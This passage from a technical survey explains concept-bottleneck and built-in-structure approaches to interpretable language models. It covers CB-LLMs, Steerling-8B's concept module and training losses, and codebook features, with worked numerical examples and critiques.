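The correction takes almost no extra work, and it brought accuracy close to that of an ordinary fine-tuned model. But it doesn't check whether a concept is in the text. A negative review gets a zero for "Delicious food" even if the reviewer loved the food. A business story about a phone maker gets a zero for "words related to technical devices" because ChatGPT listed that concept under science and technology. The corrected scores also reveal the label, since only one class's concepts have scores above zero. A layer trained to reproduce them has to predict the class as well as the concepts, so a high value for "Overpriced" probably means in part that the review is negative.

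In the fourth step, the pretrained model $f_{\mathrm{LM}}$ (RoBERTa or GPT-2) turns each text into a vector, and the concept layer $f_{\mathrm{CBL}}$ maps it to one number per concept. Training adjusts both to maximise the average similarity between these numbers and the corrected scores:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\mathrm{Sim}\big(f_{\mathrm{CBL}}(f_{\mathrm{LM}}(x)),\,S^{\mathrm{ACC}}(x)\big)$$

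Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set and Sim is a cosine similarity computed on cubed values, so the highest scores count the most.

The fifth step trains the classifier that reads the concepts. Sun and colleagues first set negative concept values to zero, because a negative value for "Outstanding service" could mean either bad service or no mention of service. They then fit a linear layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$ to the remaining values $A(x)$:

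$$\min_{W,b}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x,y}\mathrm{CE}\big(WA(x)+b,\,y\big)+\lambda\Big(\alpha\lVert W\rVert_1+\tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\lVert W\rVert_2^2\Big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the loss that language models also use for next-token prediction. The second term penalises large weights. With $\alpha$ at 0.99, nearly all of the penalty is on the sum of the absolute weights, which pushes many weights to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. The finished classifier has no side channel, so the text can affect the label only through the concept values.

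### One review, from text to label

Sun and colleagues discuss a Yelp review that praises the lobster tails but complains about the price. The model classifies it as negative. The table uses invented numbers to show how three of the 248 concepts affect the classification. Each weight in the table is the concept's weight for "positive" minus its weight for "negative".

| Concept | Similarity to review | Target after correction | Output of trained layer | Weight | Contribution |
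|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 3.0 | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| Amazing flavors | 0.40 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Generous portion sizes | 0.30 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

The contributions add up to −1.0, which gives "positive" a probability of 27%. Without "Overpriced", the total would be 2.0 and the probability 88%. Deleting this concept also turns the real model's prediction positive.

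The similarity and target columns apply only if the review is in the training set. For a new review, the model computes the fourth column directly from the text, without the embedding model or a class label. The two positive concepts have a target of zero here, but the trained model still activates them in the published example. It must have learned them from positive reviews and applied them to this mixed one. This is useful because a layer that fitted its targets perfectly would activate no positive concepts for any negative review.

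The explanations are not always so sensible. Another reviewer is angry that a $25 haircut now costs $32. The five concepts that contribute most to the model's prediction are, in order, "Inefficient payment systems", "Excessive fees", "Excessive ads", "Low-quality materials used" and "No valet service". "Overpriced" is on the concept list but not among the five. For a review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the top concept is "Engaging podcasts". The odd concepts are on the list because the prompt asked ChatGPT to cover categories such as media and parking. The arithmetic of these explanations is exact, but each contribution is a value multiplied by a weight, so a concept that barely fits the text can rank above a better description if it has a larger weight.

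### Why generation needs a side channel

The DBpedia classifier uses 476 concepts to choose among 14 classes. A generator based on Llama 3 chooses among about 128,000 tokens, and Sun and colleagues' generator for AG News, a dataset of news stories, has only four concepts (world, sports, business and technology). If those four values were the only input to the output head, the model would give the same next-token probabilities at any two positions with the same values. After "the Baltimore Orioles held the Tampa Bay Devil", the sports value could make sports words more likely in general, but it could not pick out "Rays".

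A longer list of concepts would help, but next-token prediction also depends on grammar, spelling, names and the topic of the previous sentence. *Gated Concept Adapters* (Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor, 2026) tested a limited version of the task, in which a Qwen model had to fill in a missing verb through learned concept variables. A matched model without the concepts was still better at ranking the right word within the full vocabulary.

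Sun and colleagues therefore put a second layer next to the concept layer. They call it the unsupervised layer, because its variables have no labels. Both layers read the hidden state of the pretrained model, and the output head reads both. Leaving out any bias term, the logit of token $y$ is

$$\ell_y=\sum_{c=1}^{k}a_c\,W_{c,y}+\sum_{j}u_j\,U_{j,y}$$

where $a_c$ is the value of concept $c$, the $u_j$ are the values of the unsupervised layer, and $W$ and $U$ are the matching parts of the output head. The first sum is the contribution of the named concepts and the second is the side channel. The survey by Gao and colleagues classifies CB-LLMs as hybrid bottlenecks for this reason. As with the formula of Madsen and colleagues, nothing in it stops the side channel from doing all the work.

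### Keeping the concepts out of the side channel

To prevent this, Sun and colleagues train the unsupervised layer against an adversary, a linear classifier $g$ that predicts the concept from that layer's output. The total loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\mathcal{L}_t+\mathcal{L}_d+\mathcal{L}_e+\lambda R(W)$$

- The concept loss $\mathcal{L}_c$ is the cross-entropy between the concept layer's output and the text's concept label. It ties each variable to its name.
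- The token loss $\mathcal{L}_t$ is the ordinary next-token loss, computed from both layers together.
- The detection loss $\mathcal{L}_d$ is the cross-entropy of the adversary's guesses. It trains $g$ to find any trace of the concept in the unsupervised layer.
- The negative entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_e=\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that $g$ gives to concept $i$, trains the unsupervised layer to leave $g$ with nothing to go on.
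- The penalty $R(W)$ is the same as in the classifier. It keeps the weights from concepts to tokens sparse.

Suppose the adversary assigns 97% probability to the correct one of the four AG News concepts and 1% to each of the others. Its detection loss is 0.03, and the negative entropy loss is −0.17. If the unsupervised layer changes so that the adversary can only assign 25% to each concept, the detection loss rises to 1.39 and the negative entropy loss falls to its minimum, −1.39. Sun and colleagues train everything together and discard the adversary afterwards. In their tests, setting a concept variable by hand changed the topic or sentiment of the text much less reliably in models trained without the adversary.

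The generative variant that Madsen and colleagues describe uses an orthogonality loss instead of an adversary, pushing the vectors of the unknown concepts to be at right angles to those of the known ones. This constrains the vectors' directions but not directly what they encode, so two vectors at right angles can still both vary with the same concept. An adversary tests for the encoded information itself, but Sun and colleagues' adversary is linear, so it would miss a concept that the side channel encodes nonlinearly.

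The losses also conflict. The four concept variables can't determine whether the next word is "innings" or "quarterback", so the side channel has to, and a layer that can do this contains strong evidence that the text is about sports. The token loss rewards the layer for keeping that evidence while the negative entropy loss penalises it, so training ends in a compromise. I don't expect any version of this design to completely remove a broad topic from a side channel that helps predict words about that topic.

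### Two to fourteen concepts

The classifiers have hundreds of concepts, but the generators have very few, because Sun and colleagues use the datasets' class labels as the concepts. AG News has four, DBpedia has 14, and each review dataset has two (positive and negative). They also built a chatbot with four concept variables. Two detect whether the user's request is benign or harmful, and the other two make the response benign or toxic.

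This limits how much of a generator's output the concepts can explain. The concept part of a prediction can show that a word fits a sports story, but the reasons for choosing that word over other sports words are all in the side channel. A user can turn up "sports" but has no variable for baseball, sarcasm or a false claim. Because the concept loss assumes one correct label per text, a story about a football club's finances has to count as either sports or business.

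Sun and colleagues point out that they could use sentence embeddings to score concepts for generation, as they do for classification. It is unclear how well this would scale. Automatic concept correction needs a class label, which ordinary text doesn't have. The adversarial losses are written for a single correct concept and would need changing for texts that express dozens. Removing hundreds of concepts from the side channel would also leave it with less information for predicting tokens.

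The generators are also specialised. Sun and colleagues fine-tune Llama 3 on at most 100,000 texts from one dataset, and the resulting model writes film reviews or news items. Their experiments therefore show that one can add a few named controls to a large pretrained model, but not that one can make its decisions in general depend on named concepts.

### Extensions in 2025 and 2026

Much of the later work returns to classification and tries to improve the concept list. In *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, Bhan, Choho and colleagues (2025) object that CB-LLMs and C3M use more concepts than they need and don't ensure that the model detects them accurately. Their method, CT-CBM, uses a 9-billion-parameter language model to tag each text with topics, then merges similar tags, so that "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature" both become "supernatural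 entities". It ranks the resulting concepts by their importance to an existing classifier multiplied by how easily a linear rule can detect them.

CT-CBM uses a side channel to decide when to stop adding concepts. It trains one bottleneck with a side channel and one without, and adds concepts until the one without performs about as well. CT-CBM then deletes the side channel, because the concepts contain the information the task needs. For open-ended generation, this procedure would probably never stop.

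Two methods from 2026 use even fewer resources. *AnyBottle* (2026) picks concepts from an unsupervised pool, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. In each round it adds the concept that best explains where the bottleneck still disagrees with an ordinary classifier. The finished model uses fewer concepts on easy texts than on hard ones. *Adaptive Concept Discovery for Interpretable Few-Shot Text Classification* (Zheng, Liu and Chen, 2026) classifies texts only by their similarity to the concepts. It needs no trained concept layer, so it can work with only a few examples.

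Bidusa and Markovitch (2025), in *Concept Layers*, put the concepts inside the model instead of at its end. They search Wikipedia's category graph for 100 categories that separate the texts well, and run each category's name or description through the model's early layers to get a vector. With these vectors, scaled to length one, as the rows of a matrix $M$, the concept layer replaces the hidden state $h$ with

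$$h'=M^{+}Mh$$

where $Mh$ lists how strongly the hidden state matches each concept and $M^{+}$, the pseudo-inverse of $M$, converts the list back into a hidden state. There is no side channel around this layer. Whatever the 100 concepts fail to capture of the 384 dimensions is lost, and Bidusa and Markovitch briefly retrain the later layers to cope. They tested a small sentence embedding model, and its classification accuracy hardly changed.

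The preserved accuracy shows that the space spanned by the 100 vectors is large enough, but it does not show that the model uses the named categories as a person would. The matrix $M^{+}M$ keeps the part of the hidden state that lies in that space, so any other 100 vectors that span the same space would produce exactly the same $h'$, whatever their names.

Ranjbar and colleagues attach small concept layers at several depths of a pretrained model, learn the variables without concept labels, and then use a language model to help name them from the phrases that activate them. Their classifier takes only these variables as input, although the hidden states still pass from layer to layer as usual. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) combines learned features with concepts named in advance. It prunes the less useful features of a sparse autoencoder and adds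 variables for the named concepts. In LLaVA, a model that writes text about images, the added variables were easier to interpret than the remaining features.

*The Illusion of Control* (Bing and Shao, 2026) is the most direct extension of CB-LLM generation. Its models generate reviews with several attributes at once, such as sentiment, cuisine and tense, and store each attribute as 32 numbers instead of one. During training, an encoder computes these numbers from a real review, and the generator learns to reproduce the review using them. Generating a new review requires finding suitable numbers without a review to encode.

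The obvious way to choose the numbers is to search for ones that the model's own attribute classifiers assign to the desired attributes. Bing and Shao found that this search satisfied the classifiers, but the generated text matched the desired attributes no better than chance. The numbers it found were three to seven times farther from those seen in training than numbers that worked. They controlled the same models much better when they used a small network to predict the average numbers for each combination of attributes. Tan and colleagues had taken a similar precaution in C3M, where a person who corrects a concept to "positive" sets it to the 95th percentile of its training values.

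The 32 numbers also contain information beyond the attribute they are named after. In one model, they varied more among reviews with identical attributes (a standard deviation of 0.43) than their averages did between different combinations of attributes (0.33). Most of the variation among reviews with identical attributes comes from the individual sentences that the encoder read.

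## The case for training on named concepts from the start: Steerling-8B

Sun and colleagues added a handful of named concepts to an already trained language model. Guide Labs, a company that Aya Abdelsalam Ismail and Julius Adebayo helped found, instead trains models from scratch on text labeled with concepts. Its model Steerling-8B, released in February 2026, has 8 billion parameters and 33,732 named concepts.

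The company holds that an explanation is reliable only if training made it so. *Interpretable Intelligence* (Adebayo, 2024) argues that reverse engineering trained models has produced plausible-looking explanations, but no systems that people can reliably steer. Madsen and colleagues, who built Steerling, attribute this to the training objective. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so it does not push a model to arrange its hidden states into units that a person would recognise, or to respond sensibly when someone removes a word from the input. Post-hoc methods assume that such properties exist and try to recover them.

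Madsen and colleagues concede that post-hoc methods can succeed in principle, but argue that nothing guarantees they will. This claim is weaker than the company's slogan and easier to defend, because researchers can also check a post-hoc explanation by experiment, as Gao and Gao did with their transplants. It is harder to determine how much of this guarantee training can provide.

### Five conditions for a reliable explanation

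Madsen and colleagues call a model inherently interpretable if its training procedure makes it meet five conditions.

- Nativeness: the variables in the explanation must be part of the computation that produces the output. A probe fails this condition, because the model never uses its result.
- Agreement: the explanation must predict the effect of an edit before anyone makes it. If $\hat\Delta\ell_y$ is the predicted change in a logit and $\Delta\ell_y$ the actual change, then $|\Delta\ell_y-\hat\Delta\ell_y|\le\xi$ for some small tolerance $\xi$. Gradient methods can fail here. They measure how a logit reacts to a tiny change in a word's vector, and might suggest that deleting the word costs 0.2 when it really costs 3.
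- Validity: the edit must put the model in a kind of state that it encountered in training. Some methods test a word's importance by replacing its vector with zeros. A model that has never seen such a vector may react to the strangeness of the input, whatever the importance of the word.
- Interpretation: the name must accurately describe what the variable encodes. A "sports" variable that also encodes gender fails this condition, even if it meets the other four.
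- Coverage: the variables must together account for at least a fraction $\zeta$ of the prediction, and the explanation must report the rest. A model fails if its residual does nearly all the work.

The definition does not set values for $\xi$ and $\zeta$, so whether a model counts as inherently interpretable depends on the chosen tolerance and threshold. The definition also applies only to specified kinds of explanation. Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand every neuron or attention head in Steerling.

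An architecture can ensure nativeness and, for some edits, agreement. Validity depends on what the model sees in training, and interpretation and coverage depend on the concept labels and the losses, so Guide Labs had to change the whole training process.

### From images to proteins

The design began with image generators. In *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models*, Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues (2024) inserted a concept layer into three types of generative model. They added a concept loss, and an orthogonality loss between the known and unknown concepts.

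*Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) then applied the idea to proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model treats each amino acid as a token. The paper's model, CB-pLM, learns by predicting amino acids hidden behind a mask token. Its 718 concepts include molecular weight, electric charge and the organism the protein comes from. Software can compute many of these from the sequence, and databases supply others.

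A transformer first produces a hidden state $h_0$ that summarises the whole protein. A concept network $g$ maps it to concept values $\hat c=g(h_0)$, and each value scales a learned vector $e_i$ to give $z_i=\hat c_i e_i$. A second network produces an unknown vector $\tilde h_M$ for each masked position $M$. The model joins all these vectors end to end, and one linear layer turns them into probabilities:

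$$\hat x_M=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W\,[z_1,\dots,z_k,\tilde h_M]\big)$$

Ismail and colleagues built versions with 24 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained the concept layer independently to reduce leakage, as Koh and colleagues did in one of their variants. The concept loss is the squared error between predicted and true concept values, excluding missing values.

Because the last layer is linear, a chemist can check its weights against textbook knowledge. In the smallest model, the three aromatic amino acids have high weights for the "aromaticity" concept. Histidine has a higher weight for charge at pH 6 than at pH 7, as expected from its chemistry. This is good evidence that the variables roughly match their names. But Ismail and colleagues acknowledge that some concept information can remain in the unknown part, and that the model could then make predictions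 without using the concepts.

Training on named concepts is easier for proteins than for text. The protein vocabulary has only 33 tokens, the concepts have precise definitions, and one set of concept values describes the whole sequence. In text, the concepts can change from one sentence to the next, and nobody had a list of concepts to train on.

### Labelling a trillion tokens

Guide Labs found existing concept lists unsuitable. Dictionaries of single words miss ideas that take a phrase or a paragraph to express, and lists such as the four AG News topics cover too little. *Atlas* (Monson, Azim and Adebayo, 2025) therefore introduced a system that derives a list from the training text.

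Atlas starts from 6.6 million documents, which a program splits into 44 million chunks. A chunk is a run of whole sentences, about 150 tokens long in ordinary text and 256 in mathematics and code. Labelling chunks rather than whole documents keeps an article's separate topics apart. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion parameters, writes 10 to 15 tags for each chunk, covering its topic, purpose and tone. One passage about finding rare Pokémon received "shiny-mechanics", "informational-guide" and "neutral", among others. Madsen and colleagues report that reliable formatting mattered more than raw ability when they chose the tagger, because an error rate of 1% would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks.

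This produces about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. Many mean almost the same thing, so an embedding model turns every distinct tag into a vector and a clustering algorithm sorts the vectors into 80,000 groups, which should put "missing pet" and "missing dog" together. Mistral Small rates how coherent each group is, and the program discards about 17,000 groups. The language model then gives each remaining group a name and a one-sentence description. Several rounds of merging near-duplicates leave about 33,600 concepts. Guide Labs adds around 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 relevant to alignment, for a total of 33,732.

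To label the full corpus, Guide Labs trained a much smaller annotator on 2.3 million of the chunks. The annotator turns each chunk into a vector and compares that vector with a learned vector for each content concept. It labelled about 11 billion chunks.

Mistral Small also graded the labels from 1 (absent from the chunk) to 5 (central to it). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts that replaced them 3.50 and the annotator's predictions 2.94. Steerling therefore learns from the lowest-scoring of the three sets, in which a typical concept is only moderately present in the chunk. Mistral Small's scores could be too generous, because it also wrote the tags and named the concepts. Human raters scored the tags and concepts about 0.4 points higher than it did, which suggests its scores were not inflated, but they rated only 50 chunks.

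The list also depends heavily on the corpus and the pipeline. Science accounts for 38% of the concepts because the training text contains so much of it. In *The FineWeb Concept Atlas*, Monson (2026) ran an improved version of the pipeline on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and obtained 16,790 concepts.

### The concept module

Steerling is a masked diffusion model. Like CB-pLM, it learns by predicting masked tokens, but the share of tokens that are masked varies widely during training. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 masks and fills them in one at a time, each time choosing the position with the most confident prediction. Block-causal attention lets each position attend to everything in its own block and in earlier blocks.

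Guide Labs chose this design partly because a concept usually spans a phrase, and a diffusion model can work on a whole phrase at once. The mask also gives the model a trained way to represent a missing word, which the validity condition requires. The concept module does not depend on diffusion. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) also uses it in models that predict the next token.

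The module sits between the transformer and the output head. At each position it takes the hidden state $h$, which has 4,096 numbers, and passes it to two small networks. The known head $f$ computes an activation for each of the $n=33{,}732$ named concepts, and the unknown head $g$ does the same for $m=101{,}196$ concepts without labels:

$$k=\sigma(f(h)),\qquad u=\sigma(g(h))$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each number separately into the range from 0 to 1, so many concepts can be fully active at once. Each concept also has a learned embedding, a vector as long as $h$. The module multiplies the embeddings by their activations and adds them up:

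$$\hat k=\sum_{i=1}^{n}k_iK_i,\qquad \hat u=\sum_{j=1}^{m}u_jU_j$$

The module computes the vectors for unknown concepts as the product of two thinner matrices, which together need about 27 million parameters. Storing a full vector for every unknown concept would take about 414 million.

Whatever the two sums fail to reproduce is the residual, $\varepsilon=h-\hat k-\hat u$. The output head receives $\bar h=\hat k+\hat u+\varepsilon$, and because it is linear, each logit splits exactly:

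$$\ell_y=\sum_{i}k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_{j}u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

As in a Backpack, the numbers in brackets are the same in every text, but the transformer that sets the activations remains opaque.

The unknown concepts have to capture the patterns that the labels miss. Guide Labs inspected them after training and found one for British spelling, one for "you" in six languages and one for broken Unicode characters (*Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B*, 2026). These patterns are useful for predicting text but unlikely to appear on a list of topics.

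### The residual and the exact split

Suppose, using invented values, that $h$ is (1.5, 0.6). The only active known concept is "sports", with an activation of 0.9 and an embedding of (1.0, 0.5), and the unknown concepts add up to (0.4, 0.1). If the output head's row for "goal" is (1, 1), the logit for "goal" splits as follows.

| | Vector | Contribution to "goal" | With "sports" set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
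| Known concepts | (0.9, 0.45) | 1.35 | 0 |
| Unknown concepts | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Residual | (0.2, 0.05) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Logit | (1.5, 0.6) | 2.10 | 0.75 |

The split correctly predicts that turning off "sports" lowers the logit by 1.35, so this edit meets the agreement condition exactly, but only if the residual keeps its old value. If the program recomputed $h-\hat k-\hat u$ after the edit, the residual would grow to (1.1, 0.5), its contribution would rise to 1.60, and the logit would stay at 2.10.

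This happens because the three parts always add up to $h$, as Madsen and colleagues note. Without an edit, the module gives the output head the same vector as an ordinary transformer would. The architecture therefore doesn't force anything through the named concepts, and only the training discourages the residual from carrying everything.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo described a stricter design in December 2025. It had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs in a model of about 1.5 billion parameters and kept the residual. Leaving it out lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, from about 36% to 31%. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs reports that the concept module supplies over 84% of the contributions, but this figure counts known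 and unknown concepts together.

### Four losses

The language modelling loss is the usual prediction loss at the masked positions, computed from $\bar h$. Three other losses train the parts of the module for their roles, and all four losses have equal weight.

The concept loss trains the known head. Its difficulty is that Atlas labels chunks, while the head produces activations for single tokens. The solution is to compute the probability that a concept appears at least once among a chunk's masked tokens, treating the tokens as independent:

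$$k_c^{\text{chunk}}=1-\prod_{t}(1-k_{c,t})$$

Madsen and colleagues call this OR-aggregation, because the result is high if the concept is active at the first token or the second or any other. Suppose a chunk has the label "football" and three masked tokens, "the", "striker" and "scored", with concept activations of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The probability that the concept is absent from all three is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.216, so the probability that it is present in the chunk is 0.784. The loss is the negative logarithm of this, 0.24. Without the label, the loss would be the negative logarithm of 0.216, or 1.53.

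The formula also affects how a concept's activation is distributed across tokens. Differentiating the loss shows that training raises each token's score (before the sigmoid) in proportion to its current activation. In the example, training raises the score for "striker" seven times as much as the score for "the". Small early differences therefore tend to grow, and the concept becomes concentrated on the tokens where the model already detects it.

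This outcome isn't guaranteed, however, because weak activations across the whole chunk can lower the loss almost as much as a strong activation on the right word. If a chunk had 150 masked tokens and "football" had an activation of only 0.01 at each of them, the chunk's probability for that concept would still be 78%.

Missing labels are another weakness. The annotator marks the concepts it finds but never confirms that others are absent, so Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo say that a missing label means "unknown". But the concept loss penalises any activation of an unlabelled concept as if the concept were absent. If the annotator misses a concept in a chunk, the known head learns to miss it too.

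The reconstruction loss trains the unknown head to supply what the known concepts leave out. The program adds up the embeddings of the concepts that the labels say are present, calls the result $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ (for "ground truth"), and subtracts it from the hidden state. The loss is the squared distance between $\hat u$ and this target, averaged over the masked positions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{rec}}=\lVert\hat u-(h-\hat k^{\text{GT}})\rVert^2$$

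If both heads matched their targets perfectly, the residual would be zero.

The independence loss discourages the unknown head from duplicating the known one. Take $N$ masked positions, put the vectors $\hat k$ in the rows of one matrix and the vectors $\hat u$ in the rows of another, and subtract each column's average. With $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ for the resulting matrices and $d$ for the length of the vectors, the loss is

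$$\mathcal L_{\text{indep}}=\frac{1}{d^2(N-1)}\lVert\Psi^\top\Phi\rVert_F^2$$

The double bars mean squaring every entry of the matrix and adding up the results. Each entry measures whether one number in $\hat u$ rises and falls with one number in $\hat k$.

Unlike the orthogonality loss of the earlier models, this loss compares vectors across many positions, so it can detect when known and unknown vectors vary together even if they are at right angles. Like the adversary of Sun and colleagues, it detects only linear relationships. Madsen and colleagues consider this sufficient because the output head is linear too. Their argument is reasonable for logits, but the unknown concepts could still contain sports information in a non-linear form, so a low loss does not show that the known concepts contain everything the model represents about sports.

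### Teacher forcing and residual dropout

Early in training, the known head's predictions are poor. Even later, the language modelling loss can cause leakage by pushing the activations to carry extra information that helps with prediction. Madsen and colleagues counter this with teacher forcing. With probability $\alpha_{\text{known}}$, they replace the head's output $\hat k$ with the label-based vector $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$. When they do, the predicted activations do not affect the word predictions, so the language modelling loss cannot reshape them.

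Koh and colleagues' independent training amounts to doing this at every step. A language model has no labels once it is in use, so Steerling must also train on its own predictions. During pretraining, $\alpha_{\text{known}}$ fell from 1 to 0.5 by the halfway point and stayed there. The unknown head has a similar schedule, with $h-\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ as the substitute for its output, and $\alpha_{\text{unknown}}$ fell steadily from 1 to 0.5 over the whole run. When both substitutions apply, the two vectors add up to $h$, so at the start the output head receives an ordinary hidden state.

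Teacher forcing seems to strongly affect what the concepts mean. In the 1.5-billion-parameter tests, Madsen and colleagues compared a final $\alpha_{\text{known}}$ of 0.5 with one of 0. They used a language model to rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes most fit its name. The score reached about 3.7 with a final value of 0.5 but stalled near 2.6 with 0. The prediction loss was the same in both cases, so a model can predict text equally well with concepts that match their names much less closely.

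The chunk labels don't mark which tokens express a concept, so $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$ is the same vector at every position in a chunk. It can make football words more likely throughout a passage, but it can't help determine that "striker" comes before "scored". In training steps that use $\hat k^{\text{GT}}$, the unknown concepts and the residual have to supply all such distinctions.

Residual dropout discourages the other way of bypassing the concepts, which is to rely on the residual $\varepsilon$. It randomly sets some of the residual's values to zero during training, at a rate of 0.1 in pretraining. The output head therefore can't fully rely on $\varepsilon$, and the model predicts better if the two heads have already captured the information.

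### How the two heads became entangled

Pretraining covered 1.2 trillion tokens and took about three weeks on 320 GPUs. The independence loss stayed low for the first two thirds of the run, then rose sharply to a peak of around 2.7, which meant the known and unknown heads had begun to encode overlapping information.

Madsen and colleagues attribute this to two schedules that became harder at the same time. The typical share of masked tokens rose from 20% to 80% over the run, so the model had little context late in training. Teacher forcing had also weakened by then, so the output head depended more on the heads' own predictions. Their evidence is that the changes coincided. Short runs of smaller models had shown no such problem, and they did not repeat the long run with either schedule changed.

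Some of their other results make the teacher forcing explanation less convincing. When they trained smaller models to study scaling, they ended each run by phasing out teacher forcing of the known concepts, limiting the number of active concepts and lowering the learning rate. The independence loss fell to between a third and a tenth of its previous value. Relying on predicted concepts therefore does not always entangle the heads, and heavy masking may have caused more of the entanglement.

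The pretrained model also failed Guide Labs' own validity condition for edits to concepts. The company wanted to steer the model by adding a concept's embedding to the hidden states, but had not done this during pretraining. About a third of the tested concepts never became active, no matter how strongly their embeddings were added.

### Repairs in mid-training

Guide Labs then trained the model on another 150 billion tokens with a revised procedure, which included short phases of training with steering and several changes that affected the concept module.

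| | Pretraining | Mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of masked tokens | Rising from about 20% to 80% | Uniform between 5% and 95% |
| $\alpha_{\text{known}}$ | 1, falling to 0.5 | 0.5, falling to 0 |
| $\alpha_{\text{unknown}}$ | 1, falling to 0.5 | 0 |
| Independence loss | Known against unknown | Known against unknown, and known against residual |
| Residual dropout | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Active unknown concepts per token | No limit | 128 |

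The original independence loss compared only the known and unknown vectors. Once the model used its own predictions all the time, information about the known concepts could stay in the residual without penalty. To fix this, a second term measures whether the residual varies with $\hat k$. Each term has half the original weight.

Mid-training also limited the known concepts to the 32 most active at each token. (For pretraining, one published table gives a limit of 16 and another gives no limit.) A logit now splits into a residual and at most 160 concept contributions, instead of nearly 135,000. The residual is defined as whatever remains, so it includes the contributions of concepts below the cut-off, which are no longer listed by name. The higher dropout rate discourages a large residual.

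The independence loss fell 19%, from 1.907 at the end of pretraining to 1.546 after mid-training. Removing teacher forcing did not harm the match between concepts and names, which the language model judge scored at 3.73 before and 3.77 after. The labels seem to be needed to establish what the concepts mean but not to maintain it, at least over 150 billion tokens. Madsen and colleagues made all the changes in one run, so we cannot tell which of them separated the heads.

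The separation was lost when Guide Labs fine-tuned Steerling to follow instructions. The independence loss rose to 2.863, higher than at any point in pretraining, although both of its terms were still part of the training objective. The instruction-tuned model therefore has more overlap between its named and unnamed concepts than the pretrained model that Guide Labs set out to repair. Madsen and colleagues suggest that predicting concepts is harder in a conversation because the concepts in an answer can differ from those in the question, but they have not tested this.

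## The case for built-in structure without named concepts: codebooks, sparse experts and sparse weights

Even Steerling, with its long list of named concepts, has three times as many unnamed ones. A designer can instead drop the list and force the computation through many separate parts, only a few of which are active at a time. What each part does is learned in training. One reason to prefer this approach, given by Shani (2026) in the position paper *From Found to Designed*, is that concepts fixed too early may make a model merge distinctions it would otherwise have learned. The risk is that the learned categories may not match human ones.

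A design that needs no concept labels can also impose its structure on every layer. In CB-LLMs and Steerling, the concepts sit just before the output head, so they describe the state the transformer has reached but not the steps that led to it, for which nobody has labels.

### Codebook features

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, start from a pretrained transformer and insert codebooks after its attention heads, its feed-forward networks or both. A codebook is a table of learned vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. When a head or network outputs a vector $a$, the codebook finds the $k$ codes with the highest cosine similarity to $a$ and passes on their sum instead:

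$$a\;\rightarrow\;\sum_{i\in S}c_i$$

where $S$ is the set of chosen codes. The codes have no weights, so each one is either on or off. This discards a lot of information. A vector of 1,024 numbers at 16 bits each takes 16,384 bits, while a choice of 8 codes out of 10,000 takes only 91.

Selecting codes complicates training, because a tiny change in $a$ usually leaves the same codes selected. The true gradient through the selection is then zero, and the earlier layers get no training signal from it. Tamkin and colleagues use a standard workaround, the straight-through estimator, which ignores the selection step when computing gradients. Only the chosen codes receive gradients. A second loss keeps the sum of the chosen codes close to $a$. Without it, the codes can grow very long, because cosine similarity ignores length.

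The first test used an artificial language with a known structure. A program moved at random among 100 numbered states, each with ten permitted successors, and wrote the numbers out as digits. The model had only 128 neurons per feed-forward layer, yet it learned codes for individual states. These codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the best neurons. When Tamkin and colleagues replaced the active feed-forward codes with those of another state, the model's predictions shifted almost entirely to that state's successors.

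This clean result comes from a model with one active code per codebook, which was much worse at the task. Only 64% of the transitions it generated were permitted, compared with 97% without codebooks. With 128 active codes, the figure recovered to 96%, but a reader must then interpret 128 codes at every step.

Tamkin and colleagues also trained two models on real text, one with 21 million parameters on children's stories and one with 410 million on Wikipedia. Some codes activate on months that follow a preposition, names that start with "B", or passages about fire. A code does not always activate on the word that matches its meaning; in "fighting over the thread", for example, the code for fighting activates on "the".

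| Wikipedia model | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 410M, no codebooks | 2.41 | 50.5% |
| 160M, no codebooks | 2.72 | 46.8% |
| 410M, attention heads, 8 codes | 2.74 | 46.7% |
| 410M, attention heads, 64 codes | 2.55 | 48.4% |
| 410M, feed-forward networks, 100 codes | 3.03 | 42.5% |
| 410M, feed-forward networks, 16 groups of 64 codes | 2.57 | 48.5% |

With eight codes per attention head, the model predicts about as well as an ordinary model less than half its size. The feed-forward networks in this version have no codebooks, so they still pass on unrestricted vectors.

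To test whether codes affect the output, Tamkin and colleagues switched on topic codes at every token while the model generated text. The share of texts about football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one code in each relevant codebook, and to 95% when they replaced all of them. They classified the texts by keywords such as "goal" and "league", so these figures do not measure whether the texts made sense. Gao, Meng and colleagues note in their survey that the method's behaviour in larger models is still unknown.

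### Very many small experts

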